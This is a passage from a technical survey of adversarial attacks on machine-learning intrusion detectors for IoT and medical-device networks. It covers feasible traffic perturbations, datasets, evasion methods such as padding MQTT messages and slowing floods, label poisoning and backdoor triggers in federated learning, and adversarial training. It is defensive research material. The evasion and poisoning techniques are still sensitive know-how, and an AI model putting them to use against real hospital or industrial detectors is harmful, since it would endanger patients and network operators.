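An altered row can also satisfy every rule of the network and still be useless to the attacker. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) requires both validity, meaning that the traffic could exist, and coherence with the class, meaning that it still works as the same kind of attack. The paper gives the example of a short flood, in which packets arrive very close together. Raising the smallest gap between packets above the largest gap makes the row impossible. If the smallest gap is raised but stays below the largest,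 the traffic could exist but may be too slow to overload a server. If it is too slow, the detector would be correct to classify it as normal, so the altered row would not be an adversarial example.

### A flow of ten packets

Suppose a device sends 10 packets of 500 bytes each. The row for this flow contains a packet count of 10, a total of 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 500 bytes. The table shows several ways to change it.

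| Edit | Packets | Total bytes | Mean bytes | Could a device send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the count alone | 11 | 5,000 | 500 | No, 11 × 500 = 5,500 |
| Raise the total alone | 10 | 5,200 | 500 | No, 10 × 500 = 5,000 |
| Lower the mean alone | 10 | 5,000 | 460 | No, 10 × 460 = 4,600 |
| Raise the count and total | 10.4 | 5,200 | 500 | No, although 10.4 × 500 = 5,200 |
| Add 20 bytes to every packet | 10 | 5,200 | 520 | Yes |
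| Add one packet of 60 bytes | 11 | 5,060 | 460 | Yes |

Changing only one of the three features breaks the equation that links them. An edit that sets the packet count to 10.4 satisfies the equation, but a device can send only whole packets. The two feasible edits change the packets themselves, so the features calculated from them remain consistent.

Real rows contain more features, which restrict the attacker further. Adding the 60-byte packet also lowers the smallest packet size from 500 to 60 bytes and raises the standard deviation of the sizes from 0 to about 126. If the flow lasts 10 seconds, the rate rises from 1 to 1.1 packets per second. A gradient-based change might instead lower the mean and leave the minimum as it was. No sequence of packets could produce that result here, because every original packet is 500 bytes and the mean can't fall unless the minimum does too.

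Both feasible edits also depend on the receiver. Padding is harmless only if the receiving program ignores it, and an extra TCP packet may prompt a reply, which changes the number of packets sent back.

### Two datasets of medical traffic

In *CICIoMT2024*, Dadkhah, Neto and colleagues (2024) launched 18 attacks on a test network of 40 medical devices, 25 real and 15 simulated. The devices used Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which devices publish short messages to a server that forwards them to subscribers. The attacks included floods of traffic from one or many machines, scans for weaknesses, spoofing, and attacks on MQTT itself, such as malformed messages.

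For Wi-Fi and MQTT, the team used a network tap, a device that copies packets as they pass. They also recorded the devices in ordinary use, including switching on, standing idle overnight and responding to people in the laboratory. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) publishes the original packets and tables of features for the Wi-Fi and MQTT traffic. Researchers can therefore alter the packets and compute new features from them, as a traffic-space attack requires.

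CIC's summary of the features shows why feasibility rules need care. The median number of packets is 9.5, probably because each row averages several groups of packets, so a rule requiring whole numbers would reject genuine rows. The lowest gap between packets is −1.28. A real interval can't be negative, so limits copied from the data would allow impossible values.

WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a dataset from Washington University in St. Louis (WUSTL), combines network and body measurements. Sensors on a patient send readings to a gateway, which forwards them to a server, and an attacker's laptop intercepts the traffic in between. The laptop only reads the packets in the spoofing attack but changes them in the data injection attack. The dataset has 16,318 records, 14,272 normal and 2,046 from attacks. Each record contains 35 network features, eight body measurements and a label.

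The WUSTL team labelled a record as an attack if it came from the laptop's hardware address. That address is also one of the features, so a model trained with it can identify every attack without learning anything else about attacks. Anyone training a detector on these data should remove the address.

WUSTL stores the data as a table of features. An altered record would have to match both a possible set of packets and a possible patient. The network and patient measurements can also affect each other. If a device sends its readings as text, a change in heart rate from 72 to 75 leaves the packet length the same, but a change from 98 to 102 adds a character.

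Both datasets record network attacks, but neither is a set of adversarial examples. The floods, scans and injected readings are correctly labelled, but nobody tuned them to make a model misclassify them. Researchers can make adversarial examples from either dataset, and some have also generated synthetic records from WUSTL-EHMS-2020.

### Learning the limits from data

Researchers have mainly used general and industrial Internet of Things traffic to develop attacks that respect feasibility rules. An early example, the adaptative perturbation pattern method (A2PM), uses recorded traffic to find the range of each feature and the combinations of values that occur together in each class of attack. It alters records only within these limits. It needs the detector's labels but not its parameters.

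Vitorino and colleagues tested A2PM on two datasets with no medical traffic. IoT-23 contains malware traffic from real devices, and Bot-IoT contains traffic from a test network attacked by a botnet, a group of hijacked machines. They set aside 30% of each dataset and altered the attack records in that portion, making up to 30 attempts to get them misclassified. They measured accuracy on attack records alone because including the unchanged normal records would have hidden the failures.

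All four detectors were based on decision trees. On IoT-23, each scored over 99% before the attack, and XGBoost fell the lowest, to 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM fell the lowest, to 26.04%. XGBoost and LightGBM both build many trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Training on altered records made most of the detectors much harder to fool.

The results were different when the detectors also had to name the type of attack. On IoT-23, LightGBM's accuracy fell to 32.11% when any wrong label counted as a success for A2PM, but only to 57.78% when the wrong label had to be "normal". Mistaking one attack for another may delay the right response, but it still raises an alarm.

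A2PM takes its limits from the recorded data, so they are only as reliable as that data. A row within the observed ranges may still not correspond to any real packets, and the tests did not rebuild packets from the rows. The slowest flood in the data gives only a rough idea of how slow a flood can be and still work.

### Moving an attack towards normal traffic

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) first identified the features an outside attacker controls. The attacker can delay packets, send more or fewer of them, and pad their contents. These actions directly change the duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent, and totals and rates change as a result. The team treated the ports, the protocol and the replies as fixed.

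Their method, Distance to Target Center (D2TC), moves an attack flow towards the average normal flow. For a single feature, it tries

xₜ = Project[x₀ + c · t · (M − x₀)],

where x₀ is the original value, M is the mean for normal traffic, t is the step number and c is a small constant. Project replaces an impossible value with the nearest permitted one. If an attack flow lasts 2 seconds, the normal mean is 12 seconds and c is 0.05, the method tries 2.5 seconds, then 3 seconds, and so on for up to ten steps. At each step, it tries changing each of the three features alone, then in pairs, then all together. It stops once a substitute model labels the flow normal.

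The team tested D2TC on Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, another general dataset. XGBoost's detection rate for floods from many machines fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection rates under attack, averaged over four substitute models, ranged from 49% for a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each flow with similar past ones, to 64% for XGBoost.

The attacker's substitute models were trained on one half of each dataset and the real detectors on the other half. An outsider would rarely have data this similar to the detector's training data, so these results probably overstate how well the attack would transfer to a deployed detector.

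Debicha and colleagues describe the changes in duration as subtle, with averages of 0.10 to 1.05 seconds on ToN-IoT. Whether a one-second change is subtle depends on how long the flow originally lasted. If a flood sends 1,000 packets in half a second, stretching it by one second cuts its rate from 2,000 packets per second to about 667. The attacker would need three times as many machines to restore the original rate. The experiments measured detection but did not test whether the altered floods still overloaded a target.

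### Rebuilding the packets

Yao and colleagues went further towards real traffic with packet-level adversarial traffic generation (PATG). They describe each malicious packet by three values: the gap since the previous packet, the payload size and the protocol. The attack then works as follows:

1. A generator network proposes changes to the three values.
2. The program brings the values within permitted limits, rounds the payload size and protocol code to whole numbers, and rebuilds the packets with correct lengths and checksums. A checksum is a number that lets the receiver detect a damaged packet.
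3. A feature extractor computes new rows from the rebuilt packets.
4. A discriminator compares these rows with normal ones, and a substitute detector labels them. The generator uses both results to improve its next proposals.

PATG is therefore a generative adversarial network adapted for attacks.

The team tested PATG against nine deep-learning detectors. The traffic came from Kitsune, recorded on a video surveillance network, and CICIoT2023, recorded from 105 general Internet of Things devices. They reported an evasion increase rate, defined as

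1 − (detection rate after the attack / detection rate before it).

Detection of one backdoor attack fell from 91.12% to 45.75%, which gives a rate of about 50%. The highest rate was 99%, for fuzzing, in which an attacker sends unexpected inputs to find faults. These results assume the attacker knows which features the detector uses. Yao and colleagues report 30% for an attacker who does not know the exact features.

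The researchers also replayed the original and altered traffic in an isolated software environment. The altered fuzzing traffic took nearly as long as the original, 22.56 seconds compared with 23.95. This is better evidence of feasibility than a valid row of altered data, but it doesn't show that the fuzzing would still find faults. Changing a packet's protocol seems especially risky for the attacker, because a program waiting for TCP data will not receive a UDP packet.

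### A constrained attack on medical traffic

Very few researchers have run a constrained attack on medical traffic. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, did so with CICIoMT2024, although they worked in feature space and assumed full knowledge of the detector. Their attack solves

minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and a wrong label,

where g(x + δ) ≤ b expresses the feasibility rules. The search adds a penalty for each broken rule and increases it if the rule stays broken.

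They also developed a method for learning rules from normal records. It searches for a list of weights c that makes the weighted sum x · c close to zero for every normal record x. If a record lists bytes sent, bytes received and total bytes, the weights 1, 1 and −1 work, because sent plus received minus total is always zero. Such a rule can express sums but not products, so it generally can't capture the link between count, mean and total in the ten-packet example. For CICIoMT2024, the team combined a learned rule with what they call the dataset's known constraint.

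The detector, a neural network, had a clean accuracy of 99.65%, which is less impressive than it sounds because about 96% of the test records were attacks. By the paper's counts, the detector flagged about 3.3% of normal records as attacks even without any adversarial attack. That is a serious rate on a hospital network where nearly all traffic is normal.

Nishad and colleagues computed a single change from up to 400 normal records and added it to 3,000 others that the detector had classified correctly. The detector flagged 75.4% of the altered records as attacks, and those records still satisfied the rules. An earlier constrained method, ConAML, achieved 35.1%, and a universal attack that ignored the rules achieved 0%.

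When the attacker could compute a separate change for each record, the success rate was 97.8%, compared with 12.6% for PGD. A search that takes the rules into account nearly always produces valid records, which PGD seldom does here. This gap supports the suspicion that Grini and colleagues' filter understated the threat.

The rules in this experiment cover only some of the conditions that feasible traffic must meet. The team also did not turn the altered rows back into packets, so it is unknown how many of them a medical device could send. The changes were fairly large, with a Euclidean length of up to 0.4 on records whose average length was 2.25.

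*Enhancing Healthcare Security* (Al-Fawa'reh and Kaosar, 2026), another paper on medical networks, studies how to detect adversarial attacks against the small models that run on medical devices. There seems to be no published test in which researchers altered packets from medical devices, sent them over a network and checked both the detector's label and the effect on the target.

### Harmless messages that trigger alarms

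Nishad and colleagues' universal attack makes normal traffic look malicious, whereas most research on intrusion detection concerns attacks that look normal. Causing a false alarm is easier in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to keep a flood or a scan working and can use any harmless message that the network accepts.

In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) produced such false alarms with real packets. Their attacker controls one device on an industrial network and doesn't know the detector's parameters or features. The device publishes genuine sensor readings over MQTT but adds spaces after the reading and up to three spaces after the topic, the label the server uses to route the message. The reading stays the same, but the message's length and checksum change.

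The pair used one computer as the device and another as the server, and the server accepted the padded messages. They sent the recorded traffic through four published detectors trained on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial traffic. All four had correctly labelled every unaltered MQTT message in that dataset, but each mislabelled between 80.19% and 100% of the 83,016 padded messages as attacks, often with high confidence. One detector used no MQTT features, but padding also changes the size of the TCP packet that carries the message.

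The attack needs no gradients or queries, but the padded messages are still adversarial examples because their correct label is "normal". Some of the errors may be due to the change of network rather than the padding, since the perfect scores on unaltered messages come from Edge-IIoTset and the padded messages come from a different network. Testing unpadded messages from the new network would separate the two effects. However, Ahsan and Liu's analysis of one detector points to message length as the main influence. The checksum also mattered, which suggests that the detector had learned quirks of its training data, because a checksum carries almost no information about whether a packet is harmful.

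Ahsan and Liu then simulated a security team that can investigate 120 alerts an hour and receives between 115 and 119. They report that false alarms raised the waiting time of genuine alerts from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day. These are totals for all the genuine alerts, which would number more than 2,000 a day, so each would wait only two or three seconds longer.

The simulation probably understates the danger because it keeps the total number of alerts constant and replaces genuine ones with false ones, whereas a real attacker would add to the total. If 19 false alerts an hour arrived on top of 118 genuine ones, the team would fall behind by 17 alerts every hour. After eight hours, 136 alerts would be waiting, which is more than an hour's work.

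### False alarms on a ward

Ahsan and Liu's experiment used no medical devices, but some medical devices also use MQTT, as does part of the CICIoMT2024 test network. A false alarm from a hospital IDS would normally go to the security staff, and nurses might never see it. Its effect on patients depends on how the hospital responds to the alarm.

If staff investigate each alert, they have less time for real attacks. They would probably find the compromised device, since the alerts identify it even though the reason they give is wrong, but an attacker who controls several devices could keep them busy for longer. If false alarms continue, staff may make the detector less sensitive or stop trusting it, and a real attack could pass unnoticed.

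Automatic responses carry a more direct risk. If the hospital's software disconnects any device that the IDS flags, an attacker could use harmless messages that the IDS wrongly flags to cut a bedside monitor off from the nurses' station, without flooding the network. Requiring a person to approve the disconnection of any device in use on a patient would reduce this risk but slow the response to a real attack.

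Hasan and colleagues consider false clinical alarms, which affect nurses and doctors directly. Padded messages would not set off these alarms, because the readings in the messages are correct. The messages could still lead to unnecessary equipment checks on the ward if security staff ask nurses to inspect each flagged device. An ordinary software update that lengthens a monitor's messages might cause the same disruption.

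## What an adversarial dataset is and how one is built

An adversarial dataset is a stored collection of adversarial examples with their correct labels. Other researchers can use it to test a different model on the same examples or train a model to resist them. They can't do this when the examples are computed for a single experiment and only the resulting accuracy is published, as is often the case.

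A record belongs in an adversarial dataset if someone altered it to make a model err, at least one identified model does err on it, and its stored label is still correct. The table applies these conditions to some hard cases.

| Collection | Adversarial dataset? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flooding traffic | No | The floods are real attacks, but nobody altered them to fool a model |
| Synthetic records of a rare class | No | They are new records, made to help a model learn |
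| Readings with sensor noise | No | Nobody chose the noise to cause an error |
| Altered records that fool no model | No | They are failed attempts |
| Altered records that fool only the model they were made on | Yes | They meet all three conditions for that model |

If a researcher adds random noise to a recording 1,000 times and keeps only the versions that fool a model, those versions count as adversarial examples, because the researcher has carried out a crude search for them.

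Failed attempts are worth storing separately, because the attack's success rate can't be calculated without them. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 recordings that a model classified correctly, and 300 of the altered versions fool it. The model's accuracy is 70% on all 1,000 altered recordings but 0% on the 300 successes, because those were selected for fooling it. A second model that classifies 150 of the 300 correctly would look more robust, even if an attack designed against it would succeed just as often.

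The number of successful adversarial examples can also reveal a faulty experiment. In *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, a study of car networks with no medical data, FGSM produced 518,045 successful examples against one layer of a detector, while PGD produced none with the same perturbation budget and norm. PGD is normally at least as strong as FGSM, so the zero is probably due to the attack's settings rather than the detector's strength.

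### Synthetic records from generative networks

WUSTL-EHMS-2020 has about seven normal records for every attack, so a detector that labels everything normal is right 87.5% of the time. Baniya (2024), in *ACGAN for Addressing the Security Challenges in IoT-Based Healthcare System*, used a generative network to add attack records until the classes were about equal.

The method is a conditional GAN, in which the user chooses the class of each synthetic record. The generator receives random noise and a class c. The discriminator estimates whether a record is real and which class it belongs to. Two quantities measure how well it does:

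L_S = E[log P(real | x_real)] + E[log P(synthetic | x_syn)]

L_C = E[log P(c | x_real)] + E[log P(c | x_syn)]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise L_S + L_C and the generator to raise L_C − L_S. The generator therefore learns to make records that look real and that the discriminator assigns to the correct class. An attacker, however, wants a record that a model assigns to the wrong class.

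Baniya reported 96.64% accuracy using the eight body measurements, 95.54% using network features and 96.61% using both. An earlier study's best results were 92.71%, 92.46% and 92.13%.

These figures probably include synthetic test records. With body measurements, the detector correctly labelled 99.8% of normal records and 93.4% of attacks. The average of these two rates is 96.6%, which matches the reported accuracy and implies that half the test records were attacks. With the original mix of normal records and attacks, accuracy would be about 99%. If half the test records were attacks, about 86% of those attacks were synthetic.

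Real attacks may be harder to detect. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, trained a random forest on the same dataset without synthetic records, and it detected only 64.8% of attacks from body measurements. The two models differ, so synthetic test data may not explain the whole gap.

In *Defending the Defender*, Sheikh, Singh and colleagues (2023) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to attack detectors and then retrain them. They drew on ToN-IoT, which has 461,043 records of general Internet of Things traffic and no medical data. The GAN generated 400,000 records, which they called an adversarial dataset. They then tested three detectors: a random forest, a neural network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM).

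| Training data | Test data | Random forest (%) | Neural network (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Original | Original and generated | 61 | 43 | 57 |
| Original and generated | Original | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| Original and generated | Original and generated | 96 | 80 | 98 |

Sheikh and colleagues concluded that the generated records severely reduce accuracy and that training on them restores most of the loss. There are reasons to doubt both conclusions.

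The generated records do not clearly meet the definition of adversarial examples. The generator starts from random noise, so there is no original record with a known correct answer. Its 44 outputs correspond to 43 features and one label, so it apparently generates the label too. The discriminator assesses whether a record looks real, not whether it describes an attack. If a detector's output differs from the label of such a record, the label may be wrong.

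The 65% accuracy in the third row also looks suspicious. *An explainable multi-head attention network for healthcare IoT threat detection* lists about 300,000 normal records in ToN-IoT, or 65% of the total. A detector that labelled every record normal would be 65% accurate, and its average precision, weighted by class size, would be 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. Sheikh and colleagues report exactly these values for the random forest and the neural network.

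The fourth row is hard to reconcile with the third. Original records make up about 54% of the combined data. Even with no errors on the generated records, a random forest that is right on 65% of the original ones would score only 81% on the combined data (0.54 × 0.65 + 0.46), but the reported score is 96%. The training times in the two rows are identical, which suggests that they describe the same models, so at least one row probably contains an error.

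### A construction procedure

A more reliable dataset starts from real records with known answers. The steps below apply to ECGs, glucose readings and network traffic.

1. Choose the source data and the threat. State which values the attacker can change, at what point on the data's path, and what the attacker knows about the model.
2. Split the source data into training and test parts before altering anything. Keep all data from one patient, device or capture session in the same part.
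3. Train several types of source model on the training part. Reserve at least one for making test examples, so that the test does not depend only on models used to make the training examples.
4. Generate altered versions within each part, using several attacks and several budgets.
5. Discard infeasible records and report how many. Square-wave artefacts, which Han and colleagues found in ECGs altered by standard attacks, are one reason to reject a record.
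6. Confirm that the labels still hold. Clinicians should check a sample of altered ECGs and images without knowing which are altered. For network attacks, replay the traffic and check that it still does harm.
7. Record the original, source model, attack, budget and random seed for each example, and whether the attack succeeded. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so other people can use it to recreate the example.
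8. Hold out whole attack types for testing. If PGD and FGSM examples appear in training, the test should include a different kind of attack, such as HopSkipJump.

Venturi, Apruzzese and colleagues (2020) followed part of this process to build the general traffic dataset in *DReLAB*. They started from three public collections of botnet traffic and trained two programs by reinforcement learning to disguise it. At each step, a program adds one or two units to a flow's duration in seconds, its packet count, or its incoming or outgoing bytes. The software then recalculates totals and rates and submits the new row to a detector. The program stops when the detector labels the row normal or after 80 steps.

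Venturi and colleagues sorted the successful examples by source collection, detector, attacking program and botnet family. One file has 58,429 Neris botnet examples that fooled a random forest. Each record includes the number of steps needed to fool the detector. The original attacks and normal traffic are also available.

The adversarial files contain only successful examples, so users can't calculate a success rate from them alone. Each step is small, but 80 steps could lengthen a flow by up to 160 seconds. The programs can also add a packet without adding any bytes. The recalculated averages would be consistent, but a real packet has at least a header, so some rows may describe impossible traffic if the byte counts include headers.

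### Why the split comes first

Suppose a hospital has one heart recording from each of 100 patients and makes ten altered versions of each. It shuffles the 1,000 versions and puts 800 in the training data and 200 in the test data. For each version in the test data, on average about seven of the other nine versions of the same recording end up in the training data. The chance that none do is less than one in a million.

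If the perturbation budget is 10 microvolts, two versions of one recording differ by at most 20 microvolts at any point, whereas recordings from two patients may differ by hundreds. A program could score close to 100% by copying the label of the most similar training record, without learning anything general about arrhythmias.

If the hospital instead assigns 80 patients to training and 20 to testing before it alters any recordings, it still gets 800 training versions and 200 test versions, but no test recording has a near-copy in the training data. If the same program now scores 60%, that score is a much better estimate of its accuracy on new patients.

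Sheikh and colleagues combined their original and generated records before splitting them 70:30 into training and test sets. They had also trained the GAN on the whole original dataset, so the generated records in the training set could contain information about the test records.

A similar problem may affect the retraining experiment by Ahsan and Liu on industrial traffic. They split their padded messages 80:20 and kept separate test sets for padded and unaltered messages, which is good practice. The retrained detectors recognised the padded messages, but many of those messages differ only in their readings and the number of added spaces, so the training data probably contained close matches for the test messages. Testing on a type of padding left out of training would be more informative.

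Leakage can also come from the features. In WUSTL-EHMS-2020, for example, a hardware address identifies every attack. Without device addresses, ports and TCP flags, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins's random forest detected only 49.4% of the attacks. Also removing a running packet counter lowered this to 47.1%, because the counter had indicated roughly when each record was made, and therefore whether an attack was under way. The dataset comes from a single capture session, so researchers can't solve the problem by testing on a different session.

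### What is available for medical devices

Published adversarial datasets of medical device data seem to be very rare. CICIoMT2024 and WUSTL-EHMS-2020 are only source material for building them. Research on industrial IoT has a similar gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found no standard benchmark made for that field.

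IoMT-SecAlarmBench, published in August 2026, comes closest to an adversarial dataset for the Internet of Medical Things. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins took 627 intensive-care recordings that contain both an ECG and a pulse signal from a light sensor, and selected 1,173 clean ten-second windows. The attacker may control one sensor, both sensors separately, or both in coordination. For each type of attacker, they altered every window in 33 to 38 ways. Some alterations replay an old signal, and others add spikes, drift or a constant offset, or freeze the signal at one value.

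For every altered window, the dataset includes the clean original and the type, timing and strength of the change. Other researchers can rebuild about 200,000 labelled windows from public recordings using the released code and seeds. The team split the data by recording, but the source has no patient identifiers, so recordings from one patient may appear in both the training and test sets.

With the clean originals, researchers can check whether an attack changed an alarm. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested a monitor that sounds an alarm only when the ECG and pulse signals agree. Replaying two seconds of old pulse data silenced 38% of the alarms that the clean signals triggered. Replaying both signals together silenced 48%, and six learned detectors did little better than chance at spotting this attack. These percentages come from only 47 clean windows that triggered the alarm.

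The dataset only partly fits the definition used here. The alterations are deliberate and leave the patient's true condition unchanged, but Ugwuabonyi and Perkins chose them in advance without tuning them against a model. The monitor they fooled uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. A researcher could use the windows that fool a particular heart model as adversarial examples, though untuned changes make a weak test.

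Training on these data also risks teaching a model to mistake emergencies for attacks. The 39,882 windows in which only the pulse signal is altered come from 1,173 originals, and the data include only 622 windows of genuine emergencies. A random forest trained to distinguish attacks, sensor faults and emergencies recognised 2 of 92 emergencies and labelled 71 of them as attacks. It did no better when the team placed the attacks at similar points in the recordings. A hospital that relied on such a model could dismiss a patient's deterioration as tampering.

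### Why a fixed dataset ages

An attacker computes an adversarial example to cross one model's decision boundary, and a newer model has a different boundary. Raising saturation s from 0.3 to 0.35 is enough to silence the two-input alarm described earlier for a patient with a heart rate h of 0.6. Suppose a dataset stores this example, and the manufacturer later releases a new alarm that sounds when

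6h − s − 3.1 > 0.

The new alarm gives the stored example a score of 3.6 − 0.35 − 3.1 = 0.15, so it correctly sounds. But if an attacker leaves saturation alone and lowers heart rate to 0.55, a change of the same size as in the stored example, the score falls to 3.3 − 0.3 − 3.1 = −0.1 and the alarm stays silent.

A public dataset also loses value as a test once developers train on it. It becomes outdated as devices and their normal traffic change, and the sources of DReLAB date from 2018 or earlier. Developers can still use a stored dataset to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. To measure the robust accuracy of a new model, researchers need to run the attacks again on that model, and adapt them if it has a defence.

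### Adversarial examples and poisoned labels

Adversarial examples in training data can help or harm a model, depending on their labels. The table shows three versions of a network flood that might appear in an intrusion detection system's training data.

| Training record | Label | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flood altered to look normal | Attack | The model learns to recognise disguised floods |
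| Unaltered flood | Normal | The model learns to ignore floods |
| Flood with a hidden trigger | Normal | The model learns to ignore floods that contain the trigger |

The first record is a correctly labelled adversarial example, as used in adversarial training. The other two are poisoned, one with a flipped label and the other to create a backdoor.

Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, tested poisoning and evasion on the Bot-IoT dataset, which has no medical traffic. They tested evasion by altering a neural network's test records with FGSM, and poisoning by flipping training labels for a support vector machine, which here separates two classes with a flat boundary. Flipping half the labels at random reduced the support vector machine's accuracy from 99.9% to 44.1%.

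Bot-IoT is unusually sensitive to flipped labels because its training set has only 370 normal records out of 2.9 million. Flipping 5% of the labels at random would add about 147,000 mislabelled attacks to the normal class, roughly 400 for every genuine normal record.

Poisoning is a particular concern in federated learning, where several hospitals or gateways train a shared model. Each one trains on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them. The server never receives the records, so it can't check their labels.

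In *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026) used medical device traffic from CICIoMT2024 to simulate 20 gateways, 16 of which took part in each training round. The shared detector sorted traffic into normal messages, two kinds of flood, and spoofing. Malicious gateways labelled all their attack records as normal but left the features unchanged.

The team compared ordinary averaging with their own method, TW-Fed, and with Krum, an established method that selects an update close to many others. The table shows the detector's accuracy.

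| Malicious gateways | Ordinary averaging (%) | Krum (%) | TW-Fed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.18 | 96.11 | 98.12 |
| 30% | 82.14 | 92.07 | 97.06 |
| 50% | 61.80 | 86.02 | 93.41 |

Normal traffic makes up 80% of the test data, so a detector that called every record normal would score 80%. Labelling attacks as normal should push the detector towards doing this, so the 61.80% result is surprising. To score that low, the detector must have misclassified many normal records. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues report that training with ordinary averaging already became unstable when 30% of gateways were malicious, which may explain the low score.

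In a separate backdoor test, malicious gateways set the duration and packet rate of some records to a narrow range and labelled them normal. When 30% of the gateways were malicious, attacks carrying this trigger passed as normal 91.5% of the time under ordinary averaging, 21.3% under Krum and 6.8% under TW-Fed.

TW-Fed gives each gateway a trust score. The gateway sends a short summary of its update, and the server calculates the summary's similarity s to the median of all the summaries. The new trust score is

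0.9 × old trust + 0.1 × σ(12(s − 0.1)),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A similarity of 0.5 gives a value of about 0.99, and a similarity of −0.3 gives about 0.01. A gateway that keeps sending updates in an unusual direction therefore loses nearly a tenth of its trust in each round, and its influence shrinks.

To keep individual updates private, each gateway applies its own trust score before masking and sending its update. The server can't verify this step, so a compromised gateway could ignore a low score. An attacker might also design a harmful update whose summary resembles the median. An honest hospital that trains on correctly labelled adversarial examples might send unusual updates and lose trust, because the server evaluates the direction of an update and has no access to the labels behind it.

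## Defences that change how the model is trained

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, can make a model more resistant to attack by training it on correctly labelled adversarial examples. It computes new examples against the current model throughout training, because examples computed on an earlier version may miss the current one's weaknesses. Other methods limit how much a small change to the input can alter the model's output, or train several models to rely on different features so that one change is less likely to fool them all.

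### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the largest loss that a permitted change could cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where E is the average over the training data. The attacker's problem of finding the worst δ sits inside the engineer's problem of finding the best θ. If the result is close to zero, no change within the budget can fool the model on those data. In practice, engineers only approximate the inner maximum with PGD, so they lose that guarantee.

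One training step on heart recordings works as follows:

1. Take a batch of recordings with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each recording, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Replace each recording with its altered version and keep the label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.
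5. Discard the altered recordings. When the same originals come round again, attack them afresh.

Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the worst altered input can be used to reduce the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth. Neural networks don't quite meet that condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

The two-input alarm shows what a step does. It sounds when 3h − 4s − 0.4 > 0, and an attacker with a budget of 0.05 silences it for a patient with h = 0.6 and s = 0.3 by sending 0.55 and 0.35. At this altered input, the gradient of the loss is about −0.30 for the heart-rate weight, −0.19 for the saturation weight and −0.54 for the constant. If the engineer moves each parameter by half its gradient, the new alarm sounds when

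3.15h − 3.91s − 0.13 > 0.

The altered readings now score 0.23, and the alarm sounds. But it also sounds for a patient with h = 0.5 and s = 0.3, whose score has risen from −0.10 to 0.27. If that patient is well, the training step has caused a false alarm. Real training takes much smaller steps and averages them over many patients, both healthy and ill.

The attack in step 2 has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to recognise only that narrow set of changes, did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD. With a small budget, FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and can replace it, using less computation. Examples generated using a similar network are also too weak, because PGD can still reliably fool a model trained on them.

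### Adding a fixed dataset once

*Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* used FGSM to generate altered chest X-rays and retrained its network on them. This is data augmentation with a stored adversarial dataset. An attacker can still compute new examples against the retrained model.

A fixed dataset takes much less computation. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 recordings, trains on them for 100 passes, and uses a PGD attack with ten steps. The table shows how many times the manufacturer must compute a gradient for a single recording.

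| Method | For the attack | For the parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Fixed dataset, one altered copy of each recording | 0.1 million | 2 million | 2.1 million |
| Adversarial training | 10 million | 1 million | 11 million |

Adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for colour photographs and 40 for handwritten digits. The manufacturer has to repeat the extra computation whenever it retrains the model.

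*Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* describes one way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. A network already trained on medical images turns each image into a list of features, a statistical method shortens the list, and adversarial training uses the shortened list. But the network that extracts the features was trained only on original images, so it may still be easy to mislead.

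### Network size, budget and type of attack

A model that resists attack needs a more complicated decision boundary, and a small network may be unable to represent one. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on adversarial examples generated with PGD, some gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task with ordinary training. This is a serious obstacle for wearables and implants, whose limited memory and power favour small networks.

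*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* compares five convolutional networks on skin-cancer images using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. All five networks were highly vulnerable after ordinary training. Adversarial training helped them to very different degrees. ConvNeXt, a recent design that borrows ideas from transformers, had the highest accuracy under attack, while designs meant for mobile devices did worse.

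The largest change allowed to an input during training, ε, also limits the protection. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained with ε = 0.3, kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Attackers can make larger changes than the engineer allowed for, but setting ε too high can erase the information needed for a correct prediction.

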